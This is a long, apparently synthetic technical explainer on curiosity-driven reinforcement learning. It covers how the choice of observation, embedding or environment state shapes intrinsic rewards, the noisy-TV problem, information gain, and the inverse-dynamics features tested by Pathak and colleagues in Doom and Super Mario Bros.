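# Curiosity over sensor readings, learned embeddings and environment states: how the representation changes an agent's intrinsic reward

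## What a curious agent measures: sensor readings, environment states and embeddings

In curiosity methods, a learning agent rewards itself for encountering something it failed to predict or had not met before. Researchers use these methods when a task's ordinary reward is rare or absent. The agent can compute its curiosity reward from raw sensor readings, from a shorter summary of those readings made by a neural network, or from an estimate of the underlying state of the environment. This choice determines which surprises earn reward and which ones the agent gets stuck on.

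Someone might let a curious robot with wheels and a camera loose in an office building. A screen in the lobby flickers at random. A door at the end of a corridor opens when the robot pulls a lever, and it leads to rooms the robot has never entered. Whoever let the robot loose would hope to find it beyond the door some hours later.

### Reinforcement learning and intrinsic reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it takes an action, the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent gradually adjusts its policy, its rule for picking actions, to maximise the expected sum of future rewards. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic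 Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward extrinsic if an outside expert supplies it for a particular task, such as one point each time the robot delivers a parcel to an office behind the door.

A robot that moves at random may never deliver its first parcel, and until it does, it has no reward to learn from. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem in a simulated maze of nine rooms, where an agent earned a single point for reaching the last room. An agent trained on that point alone never reached the room in any trial, while agents that also received a curiosity reward usually ended up reaching it every time.

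That extra reward is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own models or memory. Researchers usually add the two kinds with fixed weights, r = α r_int + β r_ext, and some experiments drop the extrinsic term. Aubret and colleagues also point out that an extrinsic reward function is static, while an intrinsic reward depends on what the agent has already experienced. The same delivery earns the same point on the first day and on the hundredth, but the first opening of the door should earn more intrinsic reward than the fiftieth.

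### Observation, environment state, embedding

The observation, x, is what the robot's sensors deliver at one step, here a camera image. The environment state, s, is the full condition of the building that determines what happens next, including where the robot stands, whether the door is latched, and who is about to come round the corner. An image usually shows only part of the state, which makes the setting partially observable. The observation function p(x | s) gives the probability of each observation given the state. A closed door looks the same whether or not it is latched, so two states with different futures can produce identical images. Schmidhuber notes in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* that the traditional reinforcement learning framework assumes perception reveals the current state, whereas real robots have to learn to remember the relevant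 earlier inputs.

Many papers write s and say "state" for a stack of images, which can mislead. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017), for example, builds its "state" from the current frame and the three before it, each converted to grey and shrunk to 42 by 42 pixels. Four frames show which way things are moving, but they don't show the latch.

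An embedding is a function, phi(x), that turns an observation into a shorter vector of features, and the network that computes it is the encoder. The encoder of Pathak and colleagues reduces the 7,056 pixel values of those four frames to 288 numbers. This discards information. If two images differ only in a respect that the encoder ignores, they get the same vector, and any reward that depends on the vector alone is the same for both. An embedding is also not an estimate of the environment state, because phi(x) depends only on x and so cannot supply what the camera missed. Filling that gap takes memory, which a world model provides. A world model is a learned model that keeps a running estimate of the hidden state and predicts how it will change.

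### Surprise and novelty

Most intrinsic rewards are based on either prediction error or novelty. Prediction-error curiosity uses a forward model, a network that predicts the next observation or its embedding from the current observation and the action, and rewards the agent in proportion to the model's error. A novelty reward is given for reaching something unlike what the agent has in memory or has counted before. In its simplest form, it is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken this action in this state. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) lists this form among the common ones.

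People often use "novelty" and "surprise" interchangeably, but *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) explains that detecting novelty requires some check against memory, while surprise requires an expectation and a mismatch with it. If the door swings open one day with nobody at the lever, the event is a surprise even though the robot has seen the door open many times. A corridor on the next floor may be new to the robot and still look exactly as the forward model predicted. *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of human choices and brain recordings, defines surprise by how unexpected a transition is, given the state and action that preceded it, and novelty by how rarely a state has occurred. In the model that best fitted the human data, novelty drove exploration and surprise adjusted how fast people learned.

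Both families depend on the choice of representation. Sun, Qian and Miao (2022), in *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity*, describe a stimulus as less novel the more often and more recently a person has met similar stimuli, and the more similar those stimuli were. An agent can measure that similarity only in some set of features.

### The reward as surprisal

Burda and colleagues write the prediction-error reward in a general form:

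r = −log p(phi(x') | x, a)

Here x is the current observation, a is the action, x' is the next observation, and p is the probability that the forward model assigned to the embedding of x'. The reward, −log p, is called surprisal. It is zero when the model assigned the outcome probability 1. With logarithms to base 2, it is one bit for a probability of one half and about ten bits for a probability of one in a thousand. Curiosity over raw sensor readings is the special case phi(x) = x.

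In practice most implementations use a squared error. The forward model outputs a single forecast, f(x, a), and the designer treats the real outcome as normally distributed around that forecast with a fixed variance σ². The surprisal then becomes

−log p = ||f(x, a) − phi(x')||² / (2σ²) + constant

Implementers drop the constant because it is the same for every transition, which leaves the squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings. This distance is a sum over the features that the encoder outputs, so every feature's error adds to the reward, whether or not the feature matters.

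### Error that data removes and error that stays

The average surprisal has two parts. Let q be the true distribution of the next embedding and p the forward model's distribution. Then

average reward = H(q) + KL(q || p)

The first term, the entropy, measures how widely the outcomes scatter. This error is irreducible because the outcome is random. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between the model and the truth and is zero when they agree. This error is reducible because more data would remove it. Caron and colleagues use the statisticians' names for the two kinds of uncertainty, aleatoric for the first and epistemic for the second. The squared error splits in the same way, into the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between the forecast and the average outcome.

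A small calculation shows why the split matters. Suppose the robot's encoder outputs two features: one is 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is closed, and the other is 1 when the screen is lit and 0 when it is dark. An untrained forward model forecasts 0.5 for each, so pulling the lever and watching the screen both give a reward of 0.25, the squared error. After enough pulls, the model learns that the lever always opens the door, so it forecasts 1 and the reward for pulling the lever falls to zero. The screen is lit or dark with equal chance, so 0.5 remains the best possible forecast and watching it keeps giving a reward of 0.25 at every step. A robot that maximises this reward will therefore stay in the lobby and watch the screen.

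In the noisy TV problem, a curious agent fixates on a source of randomness that it can never learn to predict. A better forward model doesn't solve this. Burda and colleagues point out that even with a perfect model, the expected reward equals the entropy of the transition, so the agent will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy. Caron and colleagues note that a bonus that never fades can also permanently bias the agent's policy away from the best solution to the task the bonus was meant to help with.

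The source does not have to be truly random, either. Burda and colleagues list a poor learning algorithm, too weak a class of models and partial observability as causes of the same behaviour. If someone in the next room works the latch, the robot in the corridor cannot learn to predict whether the door will open, however many corridor images it sees. Schmidhuber gives a purer example, the digits of π. A very short program computes them all, but a simple statistical learner that sees only a limited window of earlier digits cannot predict the next one better than chance. So whether prediction error will go away depends on what the agent can observe and what its model can express, as well as on the world.

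### Schmidhuber's early proposals

Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, rewarded a controller whenever its world model's predictions were wrong. The model was supposed to improve wherever the controller went, so that the reward there would shrink and the controller would move on. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, which Schmidhuber published the same year, identifies a flaw in this method. In a non-deterministic environment, the controller will concentrate on the unpredictable parts, where it keeps collecting reward even though the model cannot be expected to improve.

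Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward improvement in prediction. A second module learns how reliable the world model's predictions are in each situation, and the agent's reward is the change in that reliability. In the calculation above, the lever produces reward only while its error falls from 0.25 to 0, and the screen produces none because its error stays at 0.25. Schmidhuber tested this in an artificial two-dimensional world with 100 discrete states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. But random exploration is a weak baseline, and the paper reports no comparison with the older reward for prediction error, so the experiment supports directed exploration more firmly than it supports rewarding improvement in particular.

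*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) contrasts an agent that always stays in the dark with one in front of a screen of white noise. The first soon predicts everything and the second never predicts anything, so neither can learn to compress its data any further, and Schmidhuber counts both situations as boring. Burda and colleagues (2018) called the noisy TV a common thought experiment, then built one. Schmidhuber had also proposed, in 1995, a reward based on information gain, which is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the world or about its model's parameters. Another random frame hardly changes these beliefs, so it earns hardly any reward.

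Improvement is harder to measure than to describe. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it, so they focused on the embedding instead. Later researchers have returned to rewarding learning progress, using modern networks.

### The true state and the relevant state

Giving a robot direct access to the environment state instead of a camera would not necessarily solve this problem. The world in the 1991 experiment had no pixels, only 100 discrete states, and Schmidhuber still needed a way to keep the agent away from the random ones. Pathak and colleagues also attribute the problem to the state space, parts of which "simply cannot be modeled", and they add that tables of visit counts suffer from it too. Their example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze.

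The true state of the office building includes the position of every leaf outside the window, the time on the lobby clock, and the contents of the random number generator that drives the screen. If the clock records the date as well as the hour, no complete state ever recurs. A novelty reward that counts visits to complete states then gives every state a count of 1, so each step earns the same reward in the lobby as behind the door, and the reward no longer guides the agent. Prediction error over complete states works little better. Once the state includes the generator's memory, a fixed rule determines the next frame, so in theory there is no irreducible error, but a network that cannot work out the rule makes the same errors as before. A robot with a cheap camera pointed at the floor would explore this building better than one with access to the building's complete state.

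A designer wants the agent to measure the relevant state. Pathak and colleagues propose identifying it by sorting whatever can change the agent's observations into three groups: things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that can affect it, and things it neither controls nor is affected by. The lever and the door are in the first group, a cleaner's trolley that may block the corridor is in the second, and the leaves are in the third. On their account, a good feature space models the first two groups and ignores the third. Their criterion is influence, which is not quite the same as usefulness, since someone who planned to ask the robot about the weather would want it to notice the leaves.

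Sensor readings include irrelevant details, such as the flicker, and leave out relevant ones, such as the latch. The true state leaves out nothing, so a reward based on it can also respond to irrelevant details.

The true state is available only in simulation. A programmer who simulates the building can read the robot's coordinates and the state of the latch from the computer's memory, and can write a counter that records which squares of the floor plan the robot has visited. Such a counter can work very well because a person has already decided that position matters and the clock does not. That choice makes the counter a hand-made embedding of the state, and the person deserves part of the credit for any success. A physical robot has no access to the true state, and neither does a program that learns a video game from screen images. Burda and colleagues note that this also makes it hard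 to train an encoder in advance. Without the game's internal state, nobody can gather a representative set of its scenes, and images from random play come mostly from near the starting point. The agent therefore tends to train its encoder on its own experience while already using that encoder to compute its reward.

Any agent in this position raises three questions. Which differences in the world does the embedding preserve, so that they can affect the reward? Which does it discard, and do those include the latch as well as the flicker? What happens to the reward when further training changes the embedding but the building and the robot's knowledge of it stay the same?

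## How the embedding enters the reward

The squared-error reward, without its constants, is

r = ||f(x, a) − phi(x')||²

Here the forward model predicts the embedding phi(x'). It can mispredict any detail that phi(x') retains, and the robot earns reward for that error.

### Splitting the expected reward

The split of this reward into a reducible and an irreducible part takes only a few lines to derive. Let m(x, a) be the average of phi(x') over all the images that might follow the same x and a. The error then runs in two steps, from the forecast to the average and from the average to the actual outcome:

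f(x, a) − phi(x') = [f(x, a) − m(x, a)] + [m(x, a) − phi(x')]

Squaring this gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. The product averages to zero, because f − m does not depend on which image turns up, and m − phi(x') has an average of zero by the definition of m. This leaves

E[r | x, a] = ||f(x, a) − m(x, a)||² + E[ ||phi(x') − m(x, a)||² | x, a ]

The squared distance between f and m is the model error, which training can reduce by moving f towards m. The rest is the outcome variance, which is the variance of each feature of phi(x') given x and a, summed over the features. It does not depend on the forward model f, so training f cannot change it.

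In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) describe how a model trained on squared error approaches the conditional average m, until the remaining error is the noise floor. (Other losses lead to other statistics; absolute error, for example, leads to the median.) They add that the best forecast a network of limited size can reach may fall short of m, so some model error can also remain permanently.

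In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) therefore split the error more finely, into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the outcome variance above. Bias is the model's average error over many possible training histories, and variance is how much its forecast would differ between those histories. More data reduces the variance. They therefore argue that a curious agent should look for places where the variance is large, although the agent observes only the total error.

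### Which variance the embedding lets in

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) writes the next observation as a part that the agent can learn plus noise that it cannot. If the embedding is linear, phi(x) = Wx for some matrix W, and the noise in different pixels is independent, then

outcome variance = Σ_j σ_j² ||w_j||²

Here σ_j² is the noise variance of pixel j, and w_j is the column of W that holds the pixel's weight in each feature. If a column is all zeros, that pixel contributes nothing, however much it flickers. Tripling a column makes the pixel's contribution nine times as large. An embedding can also reduce noise without dropping any pixel. If 100 pixels each have unit noise variance, copying them all gives an outcome variance of 100, but a single feature equal to their average brightness gives only 0.01.

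The outcome variance usually depends on where the agent is and what it does. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on with a remote control. If the noise were the same everywhere, it would add the same constant to the reward at every step, which would not change the best policy in a task that never ends. Caron and colleagues similarly argue that differences in predictive uncertainty between places mainly reflect gaps in the model's knowledge when noise is constant, but can mislead when it varies from place to place.

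Many implementations feed the forward model phi(x) instead of x, so the embedding affects the reward through the model's input as well. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) defines the irreducible uncertainty at an input as the expected error of the best possible predictor from that input. An embedding that removes useful information from the input can therefore increase this uncertainty. Suppose the lever opens the door only when a lamp above it is green, which it is half the time. A model given the whole image learns the rule, and the reward falls to zero. If the embedding keeps the door but drops the lamp, the model can do no better than predict a 0.5 chance of the door opening, so the door becomes a noisy TV and pulling the lever gives a reward of 0.25 indefinitely.

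### Two rooms and three embeddings

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Room A has a screen of 100 noise pixels, each with mean zero and variance one. Room B has a lever and a door, and the door appears in the image as one bit, 1 for open and 0 for closed. As before, the lever always opens the door, and the untrained model's forecast of 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25. The model receives the whole image, already forecasts the screen's mean correctly, and can predict the robot's own movements.

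| What the embedding keeps | Reward in room A | Reward in room B |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel | 100 for ever | 0.25, falling to 0 |
| The door bit | 0 | 0.25, falling to 0 |
| The robot's position | 0 | 0 |

When the reward is computed on raw pixels, the robot goes to room A and stays there. Room B would yield less reward even if the model learned slowly. If each pull of the lever halves the gap between the forecast and the truth, the rewards are 0.25, 0.0625 and so on, each a quarter of the one before. They add up to one third over the robot's whole life, and a single step in front of the screen yields three hundred times that total.

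If the embedding keeps only the door bit, the robot goes to room B, works the lever until the reward for doing so has faded, and then has no reason to prefer either room. If the embedding keeps only position, the robot has no reason to touch the lever, though it might still open the door by accident and earn some reward for unexpectedly passing through. A designer who looked only at room A would rate the two embeddings equally good, since both remove the reward for watching the screen.

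Putting the same screen in both rooms would help less than the argument about constant noise implies. Room B would be the better choice, with an expected reward of 100.25 compared with 100 in room A. But if the pixels are normally distributed, the reward from a single step has a standard deviation of about 14. The robot would need about 3,200 steps in a room to estimate that room's average reward with a standard error of 0.25. By then the model would have learned to predict the lever, and the rooms' expected rewards would no longer differ.

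### Changing the labels without losing information

An embedding can also change the reward without discarding information. Multiplying every feature and its forecast by c multiplies the squared error by c². This uniform factor affects only the balance between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. Burda and colleagues largely cancel it by dividing the intrinsic rewards by a running estimate of the standard deviation of their discounted sum.

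The scale of each feature in the embedding affects what the robot is curious about. If the embedding multiplies the door bit by 20 and leaves the screen alone, an untrained model's error at the lever grows from 0.25 to 100, and room B initially offers the same reward as room A. Burda and colleagues apply batch normalisation to the embedding, which rescales features according to their spread in each batch of experience. The bit for a door that is open half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, so rescaling it to one would raise the reward at the lever from 0.25 to 1, still far below the screen's 100. Batch normalisation also gives a sensor that barely varies as much weight as one that varies widely.

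Nonlinear transformations of a feature can also change which room the robot prefers. Suppose a feature reads 1 or 3 with equal chance in one room, and 100 or 102 in another. Its variance is 1 in both rooms, so once the model has learned the averages, the robot is indifferent between them. Taking the logarithm of the feature changes the variances to about 0.30 and 0.0001, which makes the reward in the first room about 3,000 times the reward in the second, even though either version of the feature can be computed exactly from the other.

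Surprisal, −log p, behaves better in this case. Each reading has a probability of one half under either labelling, so the surprisal is one bit throughout. This holds whenever the outcomes are discrete. For continuous features, p is a probability density, the amount of probability per unit of volume, and stretching the space thins it out. If an invertible map g relabels the features y, then

−log p(g(y)) = −log p(y) + log |det J(y)|

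J is the matrix of g's partial derivatives, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which g stretches a small volume around y. Converting a length from metres to millimetres stretches it by a factor of 1,000 and adds log 1,000, about 6.9 in natural logarithms, to every surprisal. The squared-error reward grows by a factor of a million because the designer holds its width σ fixed. If σ were rescaled along with the feature, the ratio of error to width would stay the same, and the only change would be the added log 1,000.

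Adding the same constant to every reward is harmless, but the stretching factor usually varies with y. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) give two extreme examples in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. The first map replaces each coordinate with its cumulative probability given the coordinates before it. The result is uniform, with a density of 1 at every point, so no observation is more surprising than any other. The second construction gives each point whatever density the designer chooses, and can reverse the original ranking of points by density while altering only one dimension. They study anomaly detection, where a program scores points against one fixed distribution. A curious agent has a different distribution for each x and a, and a single embedding generally cannot make all of them uniform. It can still stretch the region containing images of the lobby and compress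 the region containing images of the lever, which raises the reward for seeing the lobby and lowers it for seeing the lever.

This distortion changes only the irreducible part of the reward, the entropy H(q). The reducible part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the ratio of the true density to the model's density at each point. An invertible map divides both densities by the same factor, so the divergence does not change.

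In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) want a reward that never drops below this divergence and falls to zero with experience. Surprisal doesn't fall to zero because the entropy remains, and the agent can't subtract the entropy without knowing it. They also treat surprisal as an upper bound on the divergence, which holds only if the entropy is not negative. Entropy is never negative for discrete outcomes, but it can be for continuous ones because a density can exceed 1. An embedding that squeezes its features tightly enough can therefore make the entropy negative and push the surprisal below the divergence.

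### Information gain and the cost of losing information

For a given x, a and past experience, Caron and colleagues write the information about the model's parameters, θ, that the agent can expect to gain from the next observation, y, as

expected gain = H[p(y)] − E_θ[ H[p(y | θ)] ]

The entropy H[p(y)] measures the agent's uncertainty about the outcome y when it is unsure of θ. The subtracted average is the uncertainty it would still expect if it knew θ. For a screen whose statistics the robot already knows, the two are equal and the gain is zero. Suppose the robot thinks the lever is equally likely to always open the door or never open it. The outcome of the first pull then has one bit of entropy, but it would have none if the robot knew which hypothesis was true. The gain is therefore one bit for the first pull and zero for later pulls.

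An invertible map does not change this quantity. It shifts both entropies by the same average of log |det J|, so the shift cancels when one is subtracted from the other. *Estimating Mutual Information*, by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, gives the general proof for mutual information, the standard name for how much one variable reveals about another. In that proof, the Jacobian factors cancel inside the logarithm. Intuitively, someone who can convert metres into millimetres learns the same thing from a reading in either unit.

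A lossy map can only reduce it. This is the data-processing inequality, which *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains by cases: renaming outcomes one to one keeps the mutual information the same, and merging outcomes cannot increase it. *The Design of Global Correlation Quantifiers and Continuous Notions of Statistical Sufficiency* (2019) derives the inequality by expanding the joint information in two orders. Applied to an embedding, the derivation gives

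I(θ; x') = I(θ; phi(x')) + I(θ; x' | phi(x'))

The last term is the information an observer who had seen only the embedding would still gain from the full image. It is never negative. If the question is what the lever does, the term is zero when the embedding keeps the door bit and one bit when the embedding keeps only position.

The inequality assumes that the observer can make full use of the raw data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) shows that the inequality can fail when beliefs about the data are uncertain. In its counterexample, an agent has to predict something that depends on how far a random count is from its true average, which the agent does not know. Subtracting that average beforehand is deterministic and adds nothing to the data, but it helps the agent because whoever chose the number to subtract knew the average. An encoder trained elsewhere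 can help a robot in the same way.

Information gain also depends on what the designer includes in the model. Suppose the robot does not know the average brightness of each of the 100 screen pixels and starts with an independent normal belief of unit variance about each one. The first frame then gives 50 bits of information, compared with one bit for the lever. The gain falls with each further frame and first drops below one bit at the 72nd. Caron and colleagues prove that the gain goes to zero as data accumulate if the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the true dynamics and certain other conditions hold. The robot therefore leaves the screen eventually, but it would have gone to the lever at once if the embedding had omitted the screen.

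### Compact, sufficient and stable

Burda and colleagues say that an embedding for curiosity should be compact, sufficient and stable. A compact embedding is low-dimensional and leaves out irrelevant detail. A sufficient one contains all the important information; without it, the agent may get no reward for exploring some relevant part of its world. Stability matters because agents find it hard to learn from a reward that keeps changing.

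Compactness covers two properties that affect different parts of the expected reward. Filtering out irrelevant detail lowers the outcome variance. Having few dimensions makes forecasting easier, so the model error falls sooner. Caron and colleagues give a rate for one class of statistical models. With d inputs and a true function of smoothness α (roughly, how many times one can differentiate it), the information gain shrinks like n^(−1/(2 + d/α)) after n observations. With α = 2, halving it takes 8 times as much data for two inputs, and about 4.5 million billion times as much for 100. This is a worst case over all functions of that smoothness, and real images have structure that a network can exploit, but the rate shows why researchers avoid predicting pixels. An embedding can also have few dimensions without filtering out irrelevant detail. One that copies a single noise pixel has only one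 dimension, but its reward never fades because the outcome variance remains.

Sufficiency affects the reducible part of the reward, which is the model error. If phi leaves out the door, the reward no longer includes the door's model error and no longer gives the robot a reason to investigate the door. When the forward model takes phi(x) as input, an insufficient embedding can also raise the outcome variance, as the lamp example showed.

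Statisticians define sufficiency more strictly. *Considerate Approaches to Achieving Sufficiency for ABC model selection* (2011), a paper on choosing summaries of data, calls a summary sufficient for a parameter if it keeps all the information that the data hold about that parameter. The paper then looks for the smallest sufficient subset of a given set of summaries. For the lever's effect on the door, that subset is only the door bit, but for the screen's average brightness it has to include a summary of the screen. So compactness and sufficiency are compatible once someone has named the parameters that matter. Burda and colleagues ask for "all the important information" without naming any parameters, and it is hard to see how anyone could name them in a building that nobody has explored yet.

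Stability has no term of its own in the decomposition, which treats phi as fixed. Writing in the time step t shows where it belongs:

r_t = ||f_t(x, a) − phi_t(x')||²

The forward model has to change for familiar things to become boring. Burda and colleagues accept this source of change as intrinsic to the method, but they want to minimise changes in phi_t. When the encoder changes, the average m that the forward model is learning to predict also changes, so the model error can grow even though nothing new has happened in the building.

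Stability conflicts with the other two requirements because telling the door from the flicker takes experience. A designer who fixes the encoder in advance gets a stable reward but has to either keep everything or discard details without knowing which ones matter. Training the encoder on the robot's experience can improve the selection of details, but the reward changes during training. Burda and colleagues rate four kinds of embedding against their requirements. Two of the four are learned. A variational autoencoder learns to compress images so that a second network can rebuild them, and inverse dynamics features are learned by predicting the action from two successive observations.

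| Embedding | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fixed random network | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Variational autoencoder | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse dynamics features | No | Yes | Maybe |

No embedding in the table clearly meets all three requirements. The ratings are judgements about how each embedding works, not measurements, and some are generous. The autoencoder counts as compact because it has few dimensions, but Burda and colleagues warn that its features may still contain noise, so its outcome variance may not be low. Raw pixels count as sufficient because they keep everything in the image, but an image does not show whether the door is latched. The table also does not weight the requirements, and Burda and colleagues treat the choice among these embeddings as an empirical question. In their experiments, pixels did badly in every environment,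 while the fixed random network, which has two maybes in the table, did surprisingly well.

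## Embeddings trained to predict the agent's own actions

Pathak and colleagues trained an encoder using the agent's own actions, which the agent always knows. From the embeddings of two successive observations, a second network had to predict which action the agent had taken in between, and the encoder was trained to make this prediction possible. For example, a robot might be in a lobby with a lever that opens a door and a screen that flickers whatever the robot does. A newly opened door is evidence that the robot pulled the lever, but the flicker is not evidence of any action. Training therefore encourages the encoder to keep information about the door and not about the flicker.

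### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module consists of an encoder, an inverse model and a forward model, which all learn while the agent explores. After each step the agent has an old observation x, an action a and a new observation x'. Four operations follow:

1. The encoder turns the two observations into phi(x) and phi(x').
2. The inverse model takes both embeddings and gives a probability for each possible action. Its loss, L_I, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the agent really took.
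3. The forward model takes phi(x) and a, and forecasts phi(x'). Its loss, L_F, is half the squared distance between the forecast and phi(x').
4. The agent receives the same squared distance, times a constant, as its intrinsic reward.

Training adjusts the three networks to reduce

(1 − β) L_I + β L_F

with β = 0.2, so the inverse loss has four times the weight of the forward loss. The policy learns at the same time to increase the reward.

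The inverse model has no direct part in the reward, but the encoder would fail without it. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026), which trains a forward and an inverse model together for planning, explains that with the forward loss alone, the encoder could map every image to the same vector. The forward model could then predict that vector with zero loss. For a curious agent, the reward would also be zero everywhere. The inverse loss prevents this because an inverse model that always receives the same input can only predict the same action every time.

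Pathak and colleagues argue that the encoder has "no incentive" to represent things unrelated to the agent's actions. However, the inverse loss does not penalize the encoder for keeping them. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) points out that an encoder of unlimited capacity could return the image unchanged and the inverse model would still work. If the forward loss also trains the encoder, as the joint objective implies, it creates some pressure to drop unpredictable features, because dropping them lowers that loss.

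### Things the agent cannot control but that affect it

The inverse loss trains the embedding only to predict the agent's actions, so it isn't obvious that the embedding would keep information about an outside influence such as the cleaner's trolley, as Pathak and colleagues wanted.

Suppose the robot drives forward or stands still with equal chance, and the trolley blocks the corridor half the time. If the robot has moved, it must have driven. If it hasn't moved and the embedding omits the trolley, there is a two-thirds chance that it stood still and a one-third chance that it drove into the trolley. An embedding that includes the trolley identifies the action whenever the corridor was clear. Including the trolley reduces the average uncertainty about the action from 0.69 bits to 0.5, which lowers the inverse loss. The same calculation, with the same numbers, applies to the lamp that determines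 whether the lever works.

Both results hold only if there is no easier clue to the action. If the camera also shows the robot's arm on the lever, the arm alone identifies the action, and the inverse loss can reach zero with an embedding that omits both the lamp and the door, even though the robot controls the door. Some outside causes affect the robot but never help to identify its actions. For example, a leaking pipe that will flood the corridor in an hour does not show which way the robot has just driven.

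*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) measured a related case in small synthetic environments. In one, each 12-by-12-pixel image has a patch in one corner that is bright or dark at random and a predictable moving pattern elsewhere. The agent cannot influence the patch, but the patch determines which action earns a reward. Pendharkar trained inverse dynamics features on random actions, then fitted a linear classifier to predict from them whether the patch was bright or dark. The classifier was right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier fitted to the features of an encoder trained to reconstruct the image was right every time. In a second environment, the classifier's accuracy on inverse dynamics features was 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points over three runs.

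The patch sets the reward but never moves or blocks the agent, so this case differs slightly from the one Pathak and colleagues had in mind. It still shows that an encoder can lose a large, visible and important feature when that feature does not help predict the action.

Pendharkar also found that the same objective could keep the patch in the embedding if the agent's actions depended on it, because the patch then helps to predict the action. The embedding's contents therefore depend on the policy that collects the data. A robot that tended to stop whenever the lobby screen lit up could lead its encoder to represent the screen. The module can have this problem because it trains on data from the current policy, which takes the raw images as input.

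There is better evidence that these embeddings keep what the agent controls and drop distractors. Ivashkov and colleagues drew coloured dots on a white background, some that the agent moved and some that drifted at random. The embedding had 64 dimensions, but the number of directions containing nearly all its variation matched the number of coordinates the agent controlled, and adding a drifting dot did not increase it.

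### The experiments in Doom and Super Mario Bros.

Pathak and colleagues ran their main tests in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game *Doom*. The map had nine rooms joined by corridors, and the agent could move forward, left or right, or do nothing. It earned one point for finding a vest, and each episode lasted at most 2,100 steps. In the "dense" setting, the agent started at one of 17 places chosen at random, some of them near the vest. In the "sparse" setting, it always started 270 steps from the vest by the best route, and in the "very sparse" setting it started 350 steps away.

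"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" compared its curiosity module with the same learning algorithm (A3C) without curiosity, and with a version that had no inverse model and predicted the pixels of the next image. A3C alone failed in both the sparse and very sparse reward settings. The pixel version learned the sparse task about as fast as the module but never succeeded in the very sparse setting, where the module scored perfectly in 66% of runs.

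Each curve came from three runs, so 66% presumably means that two of the three succeeded. If the two methods were equally good and two of the six runs succeeded, both successes would come from runs with the module one time in five. The result in the very sparse setting is therefore weak evidence on its own.

In the sparse setting the module's average score was 100%. Pathak and colleagues compared this with VIME, which rewards information gain about the parameters of the agent's forward model and scored 46.1% on average, with a median of 27.1%. The VIME figures came from another research group and used a different learning algorithm, TRPO, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward alone. But the difference in algorithms may not have favoured the module, because without curiosity TRPO scored 26% and the module's algorithm, A3C, scored 0%.

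A test for distraction replaced a fixed region covering 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The module still solved the sparse task, with a perfect score according to the paper's text but most of the time according to the graph's caption. The pixel version, which had solved the task without noise, did much worse.

This supports the claim that inverse features filter out noise, but it does not test whether the agent escapes a noisy TV. The noise covered the same part of the view in every room, so the agent had no noisy place to settle in. It probably hurt the pixel version by burying small differences in reward under large random ones, as the same screen in both rooms would do to the office robot. White noise also has no pattern over time, unlike leaves or passers-by.

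In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent received only the curiosity reward. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, possibly because dying kept it in parts it could already predict. It got no further than a pit 38% of the way through the level. Jumping the pit takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

Pathak and colleagues then moved the trained agent to later levels. More curiosity training raised its average distance from 32 to 466 units on the second level but lowered it from 319 to 98 on the third. They attribute the drop to a point in the third level that the agent could not pass. The agent already knew the level up to that point, so it received almost no reward, and its policy gradually got worse.

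None of these experiments included a fixed random encoder, a comparison that Burda and colleagues added the following year.

### States that a one-step model merges

Inverse features can lose information about something the robot fully controls. Suppose the robot is in a ring-shaped corridor with six doors, numbered 1 to 6, and at each step it moves back one door, stays, or moves forward one door. If the encoder records only the remainder when the door number is divided by three, doors 1 and 4 have the same embedding, as do 2 and 5, and 3 and 6.

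Each of the three actions changes the remainder differently, so the inverse model identifies every action and its loss is zero. The next remainder depends only on the current one and the action, so the forward loss can also fall to zero. Training therefore doesn't correct the encoder's failure to distinguish opposite sides of the building. Once the forward model has learned all the moves from three neighbouring doors, the robot gets no intrinsic reward for visiting the other three.

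*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) identifies the general cause, which is that a one-step inverse model may merge two observations if no single observation can come immediately before both. The robot can reach door 3 from doors 2, 3 and 4, and door 6 from doors 5, 6 and 1. No door is in both groups, so the model never has to distinguish a move to door 3 from a move to door 6 with the same starting point.

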